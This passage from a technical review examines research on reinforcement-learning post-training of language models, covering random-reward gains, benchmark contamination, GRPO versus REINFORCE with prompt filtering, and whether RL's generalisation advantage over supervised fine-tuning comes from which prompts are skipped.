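Chen and colleagues, who calculated that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal, agree that it makes the model's outputs more predictable. But they found that greater predictability alone doesn't improve accuracy. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues (2025), in which random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. Oertell and colleagues attribute the reported gains partly to how researchers had evaluated the models.

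### Had the model already seen the test?

A second explanation is *contamination*, meaning that the model's pretraining data included the benchmark's problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60% of each problem and counting how often they reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
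| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen many of them. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, Qwen scored 2.0% on truncated problems.

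Shao and colleagues' own results fit this pattern. On AIME 2024, the random and incorrect rewards each raised accuracy by 10.2 points, and the ground-truth reward raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, the rewards other than ground truth changed accuracy by only −0.4 to 4.5 points. But each contest has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly made the model worse. They conclude that contamination, not general mathematical strength, explains the earlier gains. But their experiment changed the training problems as well as the test. The model's old habits may also help less on long arithmetic expressions, so this result can't fully separate the two explanations.

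Another difficulty is that starting scores depend on the prompt's format. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much better on MATH-500 without the official chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends. Much of the apparent gain from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B was adaptation to that template. Shao and colleagues found that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise the untrained model's score. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B scores 41.6% on MATH-500 in their study but 4.8% in the PPO experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe.

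*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also discusses *contamination*, and identifies layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. Its tests treat questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. This largely assumes the conclusion, because a model could also start getting a question right by reasoning better.

### A stronger model, or a readier one?

Chen and colleagues report that random rewards also helped some Llama and QwQ models, a result that contamination of Qwen can't explain. Their experiments included distilled models, which have learned from a stronger model's answers, so a gain on one Llama model is compatible with Shao and colleagues finding no gain on another.

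They propose that training on random rewards does less damage to a stronger model, because a model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for those rewards to reinforce. This could explain why strong models are harmed less, but it doesn't clearly explain why they improve. As Shao and colleagues point out, GRPO adjusts rewards to average zero within each group, so if most rewarded answers are right, most penalised answers are right too.

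In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this account by training two models on the same answers. The models were two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pre-training and one from 5 billion tokens later, after training on higher-quality text had begun. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, and each answer got a random reward. Each checkpoint then trained on both sets, with 16 runs per combination of checkpoint and set. The test used synthetic grade-school maths problems.

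| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of answers. Accidental rewards for wrong answers can't explain this, because both checkpoints trained on the same wrong answers with the same rewards. Mao and colleagues conclude that some models are better able than others to improve with training, even when their current scores don't show it. Both checkpoints also gained more from the later checkpoint's answers, which fits Chen and colleagues' account. Both explanations may be partly right.

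Gains varied enormously between runs. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's answers, the sixteen runs gained 4.5 points on average, but the best run gained 66.5 and the other fifteen averaged less than half a point. A single random-reward run could have shown either a very large gain or none. This variation may help explain why Shao and colleagues found no benefit for OLMo2-7B, although they also used a harder test.

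### Did different prompts contribute?

None of these explanations is based on a record of which prompts contributed to training. In their main text, Shao and colleagues track accuracy, code use and the effect of clipping. Wu and colleagues rely on memorised problems and the arithmetic test, while Chen and colleagues rely on the mathematics of clipping and on runs with several models.

The coin-flip and ground-truth runs must have differed in effective prompt coverage, because a fair coin gives nearly every prompt a mixed group and an exact verifier doesn't. This difference may have contributed to the 7.7-point gap between the two rewards, or hidden a larger one. It hasn't been tested, so it isn't yet a fourth established explanation.

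Shao and colleagues found that randomly rewarding answers with a probability of 1 in 1,000 eventually gave gains of 15 to 20 points, similar to those from a probability of 1 in 2. At G = 8, the lower probability produces less than a hundredth as many mixed groups per pass. This indirectly suggests that the number of contributing prompts affected how fast the model improved more than how much it improved.

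The content of the prompts can affect training even when the reward contains no information. Mao and colleagues trained an OLMo checkpoint with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. They put a maths instruction before the questions in 32 runs and left it out in another 32. The model scored 20.5% on real problems before training. The best run with the instruction ended at 68.5%, while every measurement in the runs without it was between 14.5% and 23%.

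Mixed groups would be equally common in both conditions, so their number can't explain the difference. The instruction asked the model to show its reasoning and give the final answer in a set format. Some of the gain may come from practice with that format. The experiment also changed every prompt at once, so it doesn't show what happens when a reward selects some ordinary maths problems and leaves out others.

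### A verifier and a reward model on the same 5,000 problems

Random rewards are an extreme case. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared two useful rewards in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in two separate runs on the same 5,000 problems from the MATH dataset, in the same order. One run used a verifier, and the other used a reward model that scored the whole answer without access to the stored solution.

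They used PPO with a critic and sampled one answer per prompt at each step, so there were no groups that could have zero variance. They also left out the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, so the reward was the only intended difference.

They ran the same training on two other sets of 5,000 prompts. The "web" prompts are questions with stored answers from many fields, mostly science and engineering. The "chat" prompts are open-ended requests, such as a question about affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard columns show how well the model's responses to open-ended requests compared with those of older GPT-4 models, as judged by another language model. The AlpacaEval score corrects for response length.

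| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–26 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
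| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

On the maths prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model lowered the MATH-500 score by one point (five problems) and raised the AlpacaEval score by 4.4 points. Keeping the reward model but replacing the maths prompts with chat prompts raised the AlpacaEval score by 26.9 points and left the MATH-500 score almost unchanged.

Training on maths problems with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9. Yin and colleagues describe open-ended quality under a verifier as low, which is true compared with the chat run. Some of the gain probably came from the model learning to finish its answers, since the share of Arena-Hard responses that hit the length limit fell from 25.6% to 3.2% after this training.

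### The reward's effect depends on the prompts

The runs on maths and web prompts form a two-by-two comparison like the invented one in the previous section. Moving from maths prompts with a verifier to web prompts with a reward model adds 17.9 points on AlpacaEval. Changing the reward first adds 4.4 points, and then changing the prompts adds 13.5. In the other order, changing the prompts adds 5.2 points and then changing the reward adds 12.7.

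The two estimates of how much the reward mattered therefore differ by a factor of almost three. Yin and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward matters more when answers to a prompt can differ in ways other than the final result. The calculation is approximate, partly because the web verifier was a small language model and deducted half a point when it found no final answer.

Yin and colleagues couldn't use a verifier on the chat prompts, because those prompts have no stored answers. The 26.9-point effect of the prompts therefore applies only to training with a reward model.

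The two changes also differ in size. Moving from competition maths to everyday requests is a large change, and it brings the training data closer to AlpacaEval's instructions. Replacing the verifier with a reward model may be a smaller one. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a strong reward model could recognise many correct solutions without seeing the answer. If it usually scored right answers above wrong ones, the replacement would change little on maths problems. The result doesn't show that a weaker reward model, or one that scored only style, would do as well.

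### What the critic does to prompt weights

PPO removes zero-variance groups, but it doesn't give every prompt equal weight. With Yin and colleagues' settings, a token's advantage is the answer's final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point in the text. Suppose the reward comes from an exact verifier and the critic knows a prompt's pass rate, p. At the start of the answer, a right answer then has an advantage of 1 − p and a wrong one −p. The average size of the advantage is

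p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

A perfect critic would give a prompt a weight of 0.5 if the model solves it half the time, 0.095 at a pass rate of 5%, 0.02 at 99%, and zero if the model never solves it. Dr. GRPO gives prompts the same weights when groups are large.

A critic that is still learning, however, might predict 0.3 for an unsolvable problem, and every answer would then start with an advantage of −0.3. The resulting gradients cancel out on average, but each one adds noise to the update.

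Under the reward model, even a perfect critic leaves some signal on unsolved problems, because wrong solutions still get different scores. So the two maths runs probably differed in effective prompt coverage, even though they used the same prompts in the same order. Their one-point difference on MATH-500 is the total effect of changing the reward. The reward's direct effect and its effect through the prompts could both be small, or they could be larger with opposite signs.

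### How firm are the numbers?

Yin and colleagues trained only one of their main configurations, the half-maths, half-chat run, with two seeds. The two runs differed by 2.0 points on MATH-500, 1.5 on AIME, 1.5 on AlpacaEval and 4.0 on GPQA, a science test. The verifier's lead on maths problems was 1.0 point on MATH-500 and 1.8 on AIME, so it could easily be noise.

The second seed also undermines the evidence that scoring the maths half of the mixed prompts with a verifier works better than using the reward model throughout. The verifier version scored 81.0 on MATH-500 and 14.1 on AIME. With the reward model alone, the first seed scored 78.6 and 12.9, and the second scored 80.6 and 14.4. The verifier version also divided the reward model's scores on the chat half by 20, so the reward on the maths half was not the only difference.

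Repeating the experiment with other starting models gives a better idea of which effects last. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Change | Test | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier to reward model, on maths prompts | MATH-500 | −1.0 | −2.6 | +1.0 |
| | AIME | −1.8 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| | AlpacaEval | +4.4 | +3.5 | +6.6 |
| | Arena-Hard | +1.6 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
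| Maths to chat prompts, with the reward model | MATH-500 | +0.4 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| | AIME | −0.8 | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| | AlpacaEval | +26.9 | +24.5 | +5.2 |
| | Arena-Hard | +13.6 | +10.4 | +14.5 |

The reward had no consistent effect on mathematics but had a modest effect on open-ended quality, in the same direction for all three models. The prompts mattered far more than the reward for both Qwen models. For Llama, the prompts mattered more than the reward on Arena-Hard but slightly less on AlpacaEval. All three models are small by current standards, and a larger one might respond differently.

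The size of the prompt effect also depends on when training stops. On AlpacaEval, the chat run led the maths run that used the same reward model by 14.3 points after ten passes through the data and by 26.9 after fifteen. With two smaller reward models, the chat run scored about 54 instead of 61.2. With a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat run scored only 21.9, but this was still well above the 8.9 for the maths run with a verifier.

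The effect appears even with little data. A run on 1,000 chat prompts with a quarter of the training steps scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval, about the same as the full run that used the reward model on 5,000 maths problems.

Training on the chat prompts also raised the MATH-500 score by 7.6 points, nearly as much as training on maths problems with a verifier (8.2), although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concern mathematics. Yin and colleagues found fewer reasoning errors in the trained models' answers, so the improvement wasn't only in format. But the gain may have depended very little on either the reward or the prompts. In the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues recommend adding a run with spurious rewards as a control, but none of Yin and colleagues' eight configurations used such rewards. If random rewards had given Qwen3-4B-Base a similar gain, we could learn little about the verifier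 or the reward model from their similar results.

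## Do reinforcement learning's advantages come from the prompts it skips?

Two papers argue that prompt selection explains an advantage usually credited to the training algorithm. One examines GRPO's lead over plain REINFORCE, and the other examines reinforcement learning's lead over supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given answers. In both, a simpler method did about as well as GRPO after the researchers removed certain prompts. This result is useful to anyone who wants a simpler training method, but it is weaker evidence about why GRPO works.

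### Removing all-wrong prompts from REINFORCE

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), Xiong, Yao and colleagues trained two models on Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 maths problems, sampling four answers per prompt. Their version of REINFORCE weights each right answer +1 and each wrong one −1, with no baseline, so it never skips a prompt. If all four answers are wrong, it makes all four less likely.

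They compared it with GRPO, PPO and three simpler methods. RAFT, a form of rejection sampling, keeps the right answers and trains the model to imitate them. RAFT++ adds clipping and a correction for answers that a slightly older version of the model wrote. Reinforce-Rej, their own proposal, is REINFORCE with prompts removed if their four answers are all right or all wrong. The scores are averages over three maths benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

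| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

GRPO leads REINFORCE by 2.4 points on the Qwen model and 4.2 on the Llama model, and Reinforce-Rej closes both gaps. Each method has a single score with no measure of spread across training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

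Xiong and colleagues trained the Llama model with six versions of REINFORCE and compared their training rewards to find out which part of GRPO gives it its advantage. Removing prompts whose sampled answers were all wrong helped most. Removing prompts whose answers were all right did little by itself, and removing both kinds gave slightly better reward and steadier entropy. Dividing by the standard deviation after removing both added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage comes from discarding prompts with only wrong answers.

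### What each version does to a group of four

The table shows the weight that each version puts on an answer. Where a group is mixed, the number for right answers comes first.

| Version | None right | One right | Three right | All right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | −1 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | +1 |
| Subtract the group mean | 0 | +1.5 / −0.5 | +0.5 / −1.5 | 0 |
| Remove all-right | −1 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | removed |
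| Remove all-wrong | removed | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | +1 |
| Remove both (Reinforce-Rej) | removed | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | removed |
| Remove both, divide by standard deviation | removed | +1.15 / −1.15 | +1.15 / −1.15 | removed |
| GRPO | 0 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.58 / −1.73 | 0 |

When the model never solves a prompt, REINFORCE gives −1 to all four answers. For the first update from a batch, the effects of these penalties cancel out on average, leaving only noise, because the gradients of the answers' log-probabilities average to zero over the model's own answers. A weak model produces a lot of this noise. At a pass rate of 13%, about the Llama model's starting average on the benchmarks, 57% of groups of four are all wrong.

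All-wrong groups carry some signal if the model can occasionally solve the prompt, because making wrong answers less likely makes right ones more likely. REINFORCE's average weight on D, the difference between the average scores of right and wrong answers, is 2p(1 − p). Removing all-wrong groups subtracts p(1 − p)^G from this weight. At p = 0.05 and G = 4, the weight falls from 0.095 to 0.054, so the filter discards 43% of the prompt's average signal. If training improves anyway, it is probably because the filter also removes noise. Xiong and colleagues similarly blame the high variance and misleading gradients of these groups.

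The problem also depends on how the reward is coded. If a wrong answer scored 0 instead of −1, all-wrong groups would contribute nothing, and REINFORCE would need no filter to skip them. It would then be the same as RAFT++, which gives right answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0. RAFT++ beats REINFORCE by 2.2 points on the Qwen model and 3.4 on the Llama model. Scoring wrong answers 0 can therefore partly replace a prompt filter, although RAFT++ also ignores the wrong answers in mixed groups.

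### The version that should have worked

Subtracting the group mean gives zero weight to groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, just as removing them does. It should also reduce noise more than the other changes to REINFORCE, because it shrinks the weight of the more common outcome in mixed groups. But Xiong and colleagues report that adding it to REINFORCE didn't improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point. If GRPO's advantage came from skipping prompts, the change should have improved on REINFORCE.

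GRPO differs from this version only in dividing by the standard deviation. Taken at face value, GRPO's success and this version's failure would mean that the division matters. But it made almost no difference when Xiong and colleagues added it to the version that removes prompts whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong. Their explanation fits the filtered runs but not the run that subtracts the mean.

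One possible reason is how the loss is averaged. The published formula divides the loss by the number of answers in the batch, but it is unclear whether that number is recounted after prompts are removed. If 40% of groups are mixed, a recount would make each remaining group count 2.5 times as much. Subtracting the mean leaves the zero-weight groups in the average, so the mixed groups get no such boost. However, the runs used AdamW, which cancels most of the effect of a constant change in scale, so averaging alone is probably too weak an explanation.

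The weights in mixed groups differ too. When one of four answers is right, the filtered version weights every answer equally, while subtracting the mean gives the right answer three times the weight of each wrong one. This extra weight could make the model settle too quickly on the few right answers it finds. Xiong and colleagues saw a similar pattern with RAFT++, which learned faster than GRPO at first but slowed down after about 100 steps, once its outputs had become less varied. But GRPO has the same three-to-one ratio and didn't fail, so the weighting doesn't fully explain the failure either. Chance alone could explain it, since the comparison shows only one curve per version.

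A run that subtracts the mean and removes the zero-weight groups would help show whether the averaging caused the failure, because it would differ from the failed version only in the averaging. OLMo 3's training code uses this combination, but none of the six versions does.

The ablation is good evidence that all-wrong groups harm REINFORCE when wrong answers score −1 and there is no baseline. It doesn't show that skipping those groups explains GRPO's lead over REINFORCE, and it has little bearing on comparisons with algorithms that already use a sensible baseline.

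### The case for learning from wrong answers

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, instead attribute GRPO's benefits to the contrast between right and wrong answers to the same prompt. They compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers from the current model and trains it to imitate the right ones.

Their task uses an invented grammar of 20 letters, in which each letter can expand into certain strings. For example, *a* can become *qs*, and *q* can become *nd*. They first trained a small transformer on single steps, both expanding and shrinking, then gave it long strings to shrink back to a single letter. It received a reward of 1 if the format and the final letter were right. The harder strings need more single steps than fit into the limit of 256 tokens, so the model has to combine steps into shortcuts. The reward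 doesn't depend on whether a shortcut follows the rules, but the researchers could check every one.

Averaged over three seeds, rejection fine-tuning improved faster than GRPO at first but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving. GRPO's lead was largest on the hardest strings. Both methods led the model to try many shortcuts. Most of these broke the rules with rejection fine-tuning, while a growing share were valid with GRPO.

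The proposed explanation is easy to check by hand. Suppose two of four answers are right, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the right answers and in both wrong ones. Rejection fine-tuning imitates the right answer, shortcut included. GRPO gives each right answer +1 and each wrong one −1, so the shortcut gets +1 once and −1 twice, for a total of −1, and becomes less likely. In general, with n right answers in a group of G, of which k⁺ contain the shortcut, and k⁻ wrong answers that contain it, GRPO favours the shortcut only if

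k⁺/n > k⁻/(G − n)

Rejection fine-tuning never uses the right-hand side of the formula. The formula ignores clipping and the KL penalty but is otherwise correct, and it fits the record of which shortcuts are valid and which are not.

Abdulsalam and colleagues used the same prompts, group size, batch size and optimiser for both methods. They argue that a mismatch in prompts therefore can't explain the gap. But the two methods only *sample* the same prompts. GRPO gets no reward signal from an all-right group, while rejection fine-tuning imitates all four of its answers. The difference is large in the invented pool of 1,000 prompts from earlier sections, for one pass at G = 4:

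| Prompts | Pass rate | Right answers to imitate | Share | Mixed groups for GRPO | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.05 | 40 | 2% | 37 | 17% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 400 | 25% | 175 | 78% |
| 300 | 0.99 | 1,188 | 73% | 12 | 5% |

Almost three quarters of the imitated answers come from prompts that the model already solves nearly every time. Abdulsalam and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the initial direction of training. With unlimited samples and a very small step, rejection fine-tuning moves the model in the direction that raises the average pass rate fastest. Real runs have few samples and many steps, and under those conditions repeatedly imitating easy answers could add noise and make the outputs less varied. The plateau might therefore come from the missing contrast, the easy prompts, or both.

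The study does not include two runs that would help to separate these causes: rejection fine-tuning without all-right groups, and GRPO with the weights of all wrong answers set to zero. It repeats the GRPO part with a pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logic circuits. There GRPO solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for single steps, but the experiment has no rejection fine-tuning run for comparison.

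Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncWebRL*, similarly argue that a method that imitates only successes can't make common failures less likely. They tested models that operate web browsers. On tasks from websites outside the training set, GRPO raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's success rate to 45.4%, compared with 39.3% for RAFT++. For the Thinking version, the figures were 44.4% and 40.5%.

This comparison is less controlled than the one with the grammar. The GRPO version uses dynamic sampling, whereas RAFT++ learns from a store of successful attempts. The two also scale the loss differently for long attempts, although Bai and colleagues found that this hardly affected the success rate. Each result comes from a single training run. An earlier system that also learned only from successes reached 42.9%, 3.6 points more than RAFT++. Because two such systems can differ that much, it is hard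 to attribute GRPO's 6.1-point lead over RAFT++ solely to learning from wrong answers.

The benefit also varies by task. On maths, Xiong and colleagues found that GRPO outscored RAFT++ by only 0.2 points with Qwen and 0.8 with Llama. Wrong answers may matter more when a successful attempt contains many steps, some of them bad.

### Imitating easy, medium and hard examples

The claim about SFT comes from Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*. They start from a common finding that models trained with reinforcement learning do better on unfamiliar data than models trained with SFT. They attribute the gap to GRPO learning only from examples of medium difficulty, while SFT learns from all of them.

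The experiments used models that take images as input. One task was to name the object in a photo from ImageNet, with 100 classes and 100 training images per class. The other was to locate an object from a description, with 10,000 examples from the RefCOCO dataset. After a short warm-up on 400 examples, the model answered every training example eight times. An example counted as easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. These categories match GRPO's all-right, all-wrong and mixed groups, respectively.

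Lu and colleagues then ran SFT for 100 steps on equal numbers of easy, medium or hard examples. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains photos that image classifiers tend to get wrong. Ref-L4 and Lisa are unfamiliar tests for locating objects. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Trained on | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | RefCOCO | Ref-L4 | Lisa |
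|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 | 85.0 | 69.3 | 68.7 |
| Easy | 79.2 | 59.4 | 42.2 | 86.0 | 70.7 | 70.3 |
| Medium | 85.5 | 58.7 | 42.5 | 87.1 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| Hard | 85.3 | 43.3 | 34.9 | 86.5 | 69.7 | 67.7 |

Hard examples raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos by seven points but lowered it on ImageNet-R by 14. The 3-billion-parameter model lost nine points on ImageNet-R. The effect was much smaller when the task was to locate objects. The larger model gained 0.4 points on Ref-L4 and lost 1.0 on Lisa.

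Hard examples made up 13.5% of the full training set, but even a smaller share was enough to lower accuracy. When Lu and colleagues trained on a mix with just 5% hard examples, accuracy was 3.7 points lower on ImageNet-R and 2.5 points lower on ImageNet-A than with easy and medium examples alone. Hard examples also produced larger gradients throughout training, which gave them a disproportionate influence on the model.

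The hard examples may differ from the others in more than difficulty, however. An answer counted as right only if it matched the stored class name exactly, ignoring capitalization. A photo could therefore count as hard because the model prefers another word for the object, or because the photo shows several objects. The groups had the same number of examples, but some classes may have been much more common in the hard group. Training on a few odd class names could then do damage that has little to do with how difficult the images are.

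### Matching GRPO without explaining it

In the main comparison, GRPO and ordinary SFT used all the examples, while two filtered versions of SFT used only some. Each run had 600 steps, about one pass through the full dataset. The last column gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on the four unfamiliar tests.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Ref-L4 | Lisa | OOD average |
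|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 | 69.3 | 68.7 | 59.10 |
| SFT, all examples | 93.7 | 49.6 | 39.1 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 57.62 |
| GRPO | 90.8 | 51.4 | 43.7 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 59.48 |
| SFT, medium | 92.2 | 55.8 | 42.5 | 73.2 | 70.1 | 60.41 |
| SFT, easy and medium | 91.4 | 55.9 | 44.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 61.10 |

Lu and colleagues print the last average as 62.10, but the four scores in that row average 61.10, which reduces the lead over GRPO from 2.6 points to 1.6. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the averages were 56.5 for ordinary SFT, 58.3 for GRPO, 59.0 for medium examples and 59.4 for easy and medium ones.

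The filter clearly helps SFT, but SFT can match GRPO for reasons unrelated to how GRPO works. Restricting SFT to medium examples adds 2.8 points, and switching from SFT to GRPO with roughly the same selection subtracts 0.9. GRPO can't learn from every example with a right-or-wrong reward, so the experiment can't show whether selection has the same effect under GRPO as under SFT.

Even if GRPO could learn from hard examples, for instance through partial credit, it would probably affect the model differently from SFT. SFT on a hard example pushes the model towards a stored answer that the model didn't give in eight attempts, whereas GRPO only changes the probabilities of answers that the model wrote itself.

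The easy examples are also a problem for the hypothesis. GRPO skips them, yet SFT did slightly better when it kept them, by 0.7 points on the larger model and 0.4 on the smaller one. These gains could be noise, but they don't support the idea that the benefit comes from focusing on medium examples. The evidence suggests only that SFT should leave out hard examples.

Filtered SFT also selects examples differently from GRPO. Lu and colleagues measured difficulty once, after the warm-up, while GRPO effectively measures it each time an example comes up, using eight answers from the current model. During training, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos rose from 78% to 91%, so many medium examples must have become easy, and some hard ones probably became medium. As with other one-off filters, an example that fails all eight attempts by chance also stays excluded for the whole run.

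GRPO may also do better because it changes the model less and so forgets less. The starting model averages 59.10 on the unfamiliar tests. GRPO gained only 0.4 points over that, while ordinary SFT lost 1.5, and on ImageNet-R every trained model did worse than the starting one. Much of GRPO's advantage is therefore that it forgot less. Its KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04, pulls it towards the starting model, and removing hard examples from SFT removes the largest gradients. Running ordinary SFT with a lower learning rate or a KL penalty would test this explanation, but the comparison doesn't include such a run. In a similar control for F-GRPO, a lower learning rate alone recovered most of the gain on maths pass@256.

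The ranking also changed with the training method. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. When Lu and colleagues trained all the weights of the 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 50.6 on ImageNet-R, compared with 45.0 for SFT on medium examples and 35.0 for ordinary SFT. Here selection accounts for at most 10 of the 15.6 points by which GRPO beat ordinary SFT.

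In a further experiment, GRPO had no advantage over ordinary SFT. Lu and colleagues ran SFT on step-by-step solutions to school problems with images, written by a large teacher model, GLM-4.5. The larger student model averaged 53.9 after ordinary SFT and 53.1 after GRPO. It averaged 53.2 after SFT on its own correct answers and 55.3 after SFT on the teacher's answers to medium problems, so filtering helped again.

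### Where the answers come from

In the usual comparison, SFT trains on one answer per prompt, while GRPO learns from eight or more, all written by the model itself. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the gap between the two methods disappears if SFT gets similar data.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the 17,391 distinct problems in DAPO's dataset, sampling eight answers per problem. They then used SFT to train fresh copies of Qwen2.5-7B on answers to the same problems, written either by Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or by the GRPO-trained model. To measure generalisation, they averaged scores on twelve tests outside mathematics, including science, planning and common-sense questions. The starting model averaged 33.8 and the GRPO model 43.8.

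| Source of the SFT answers | One right answer per prompt | As many answers as GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GRPO-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |

With both changes, SFT catches up with GRPO. The gain from each change depends on which is made first. Changing the data source first adds 3.8 points, and then increasing the amount of data adds 5.0. In the other order, increasing the amount adds only 1.8 points, and changing the source adds 7.0. Extra data helps much more when it comes from a model close to the one in training.

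SFT on a mixture of 90% GRPO-model answers and 10% Qwen3-14B answers averaged 44.4. Hou and colleagues describe this as better than GRPO, but the difference is only 0.6 points, and each average has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions alone. They also did not repeat any training runs. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and GRPO scored 42.5. These results suggest that SFT matched GRPO on both models.

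Training on more answers also takes more computing, but extra training on fewer answers didn't do as well. Three passes through about 40,000 right answers took nearly as much computing as one pass through the full 138,000 but gave a lower score on the general tests, so having a larger number of different answers seems to matter.

Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets contain more of the rare solution methods. A language model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, such as symmetry or proof by contradiction. When the researchers left the rarer methods out of the training data, the trained model used them 455 times instead of 550 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This shows that the data affect which methods the model uses, but it doesn't show that the rare methods cause the higher scores.

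### Two tests that make up most of the gap

The twelve tests don't contribute equally. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten answers per question, so random guessing should score about 10%. GRPO scored 45.7% on it and 31.8% on the related MMLU-Pro+, while the model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per prompt scored 1.1% and 0.8%. Scores that far below chance suggest the grading software often found no usable answer, perhaps because the model used the wrong format or ran out of space.

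These two tests account for 6.3 of the 8.9 points between GRPO and this SFT model. The averages look very different without them:

| Model, one answer per prompt for SFT | All twelve tests | Without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B answers | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, GRPO-model answers | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% GRPO-model and 30% Qwen3-14B answers | 40.1 | 44.5 |

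On the other ten tests, SFT with a mixture of sources scores within 0.2 points of GRPO before any data is added. Much of the apparent gap in general reasoning may therefore come from whether the model finishes its answers in a readable form. That part of the gap could be explained without prompt selection or rare solution methods.

### Does SFT need to skip prompts too?

One of Hou and colleagues' results supports the selection explanation. They cut the SFT data to the roughly 10,000 prompts that the model had solved at least once during the GRPO run, leaving out several thousand for which they had found a right answer only through extra sampling. Maths scores stayed about the same, and scores on the general tests improved. They suggest that training a model on prompts it couldn't solve during reinforcement learning can hurt generalisation, which agrees with what Lu and colleagues found on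 images.

Results from the largest dataset suggest that reinforcement learning's benefits don't come from skipping prompts. The dataset contains 138,264 answers, of which 98,641 are wrong. Even at eight answers each, the prompts that GRPO had solved supply only about 80,000 answers, so the other 58,000 or so (42%) must be wrong answers to prompts that GRPO never solved. GRPO learned nothing from those prompts, because their advantages were zero and the run had no KL penalty or entropy bonus. SFT trained on all of them and still matched GRPO on the general tests. Training on both right and wrong answers also gave better results than training on right answers alone, possibly because many of the wrong answers contain correct intermediate steps.

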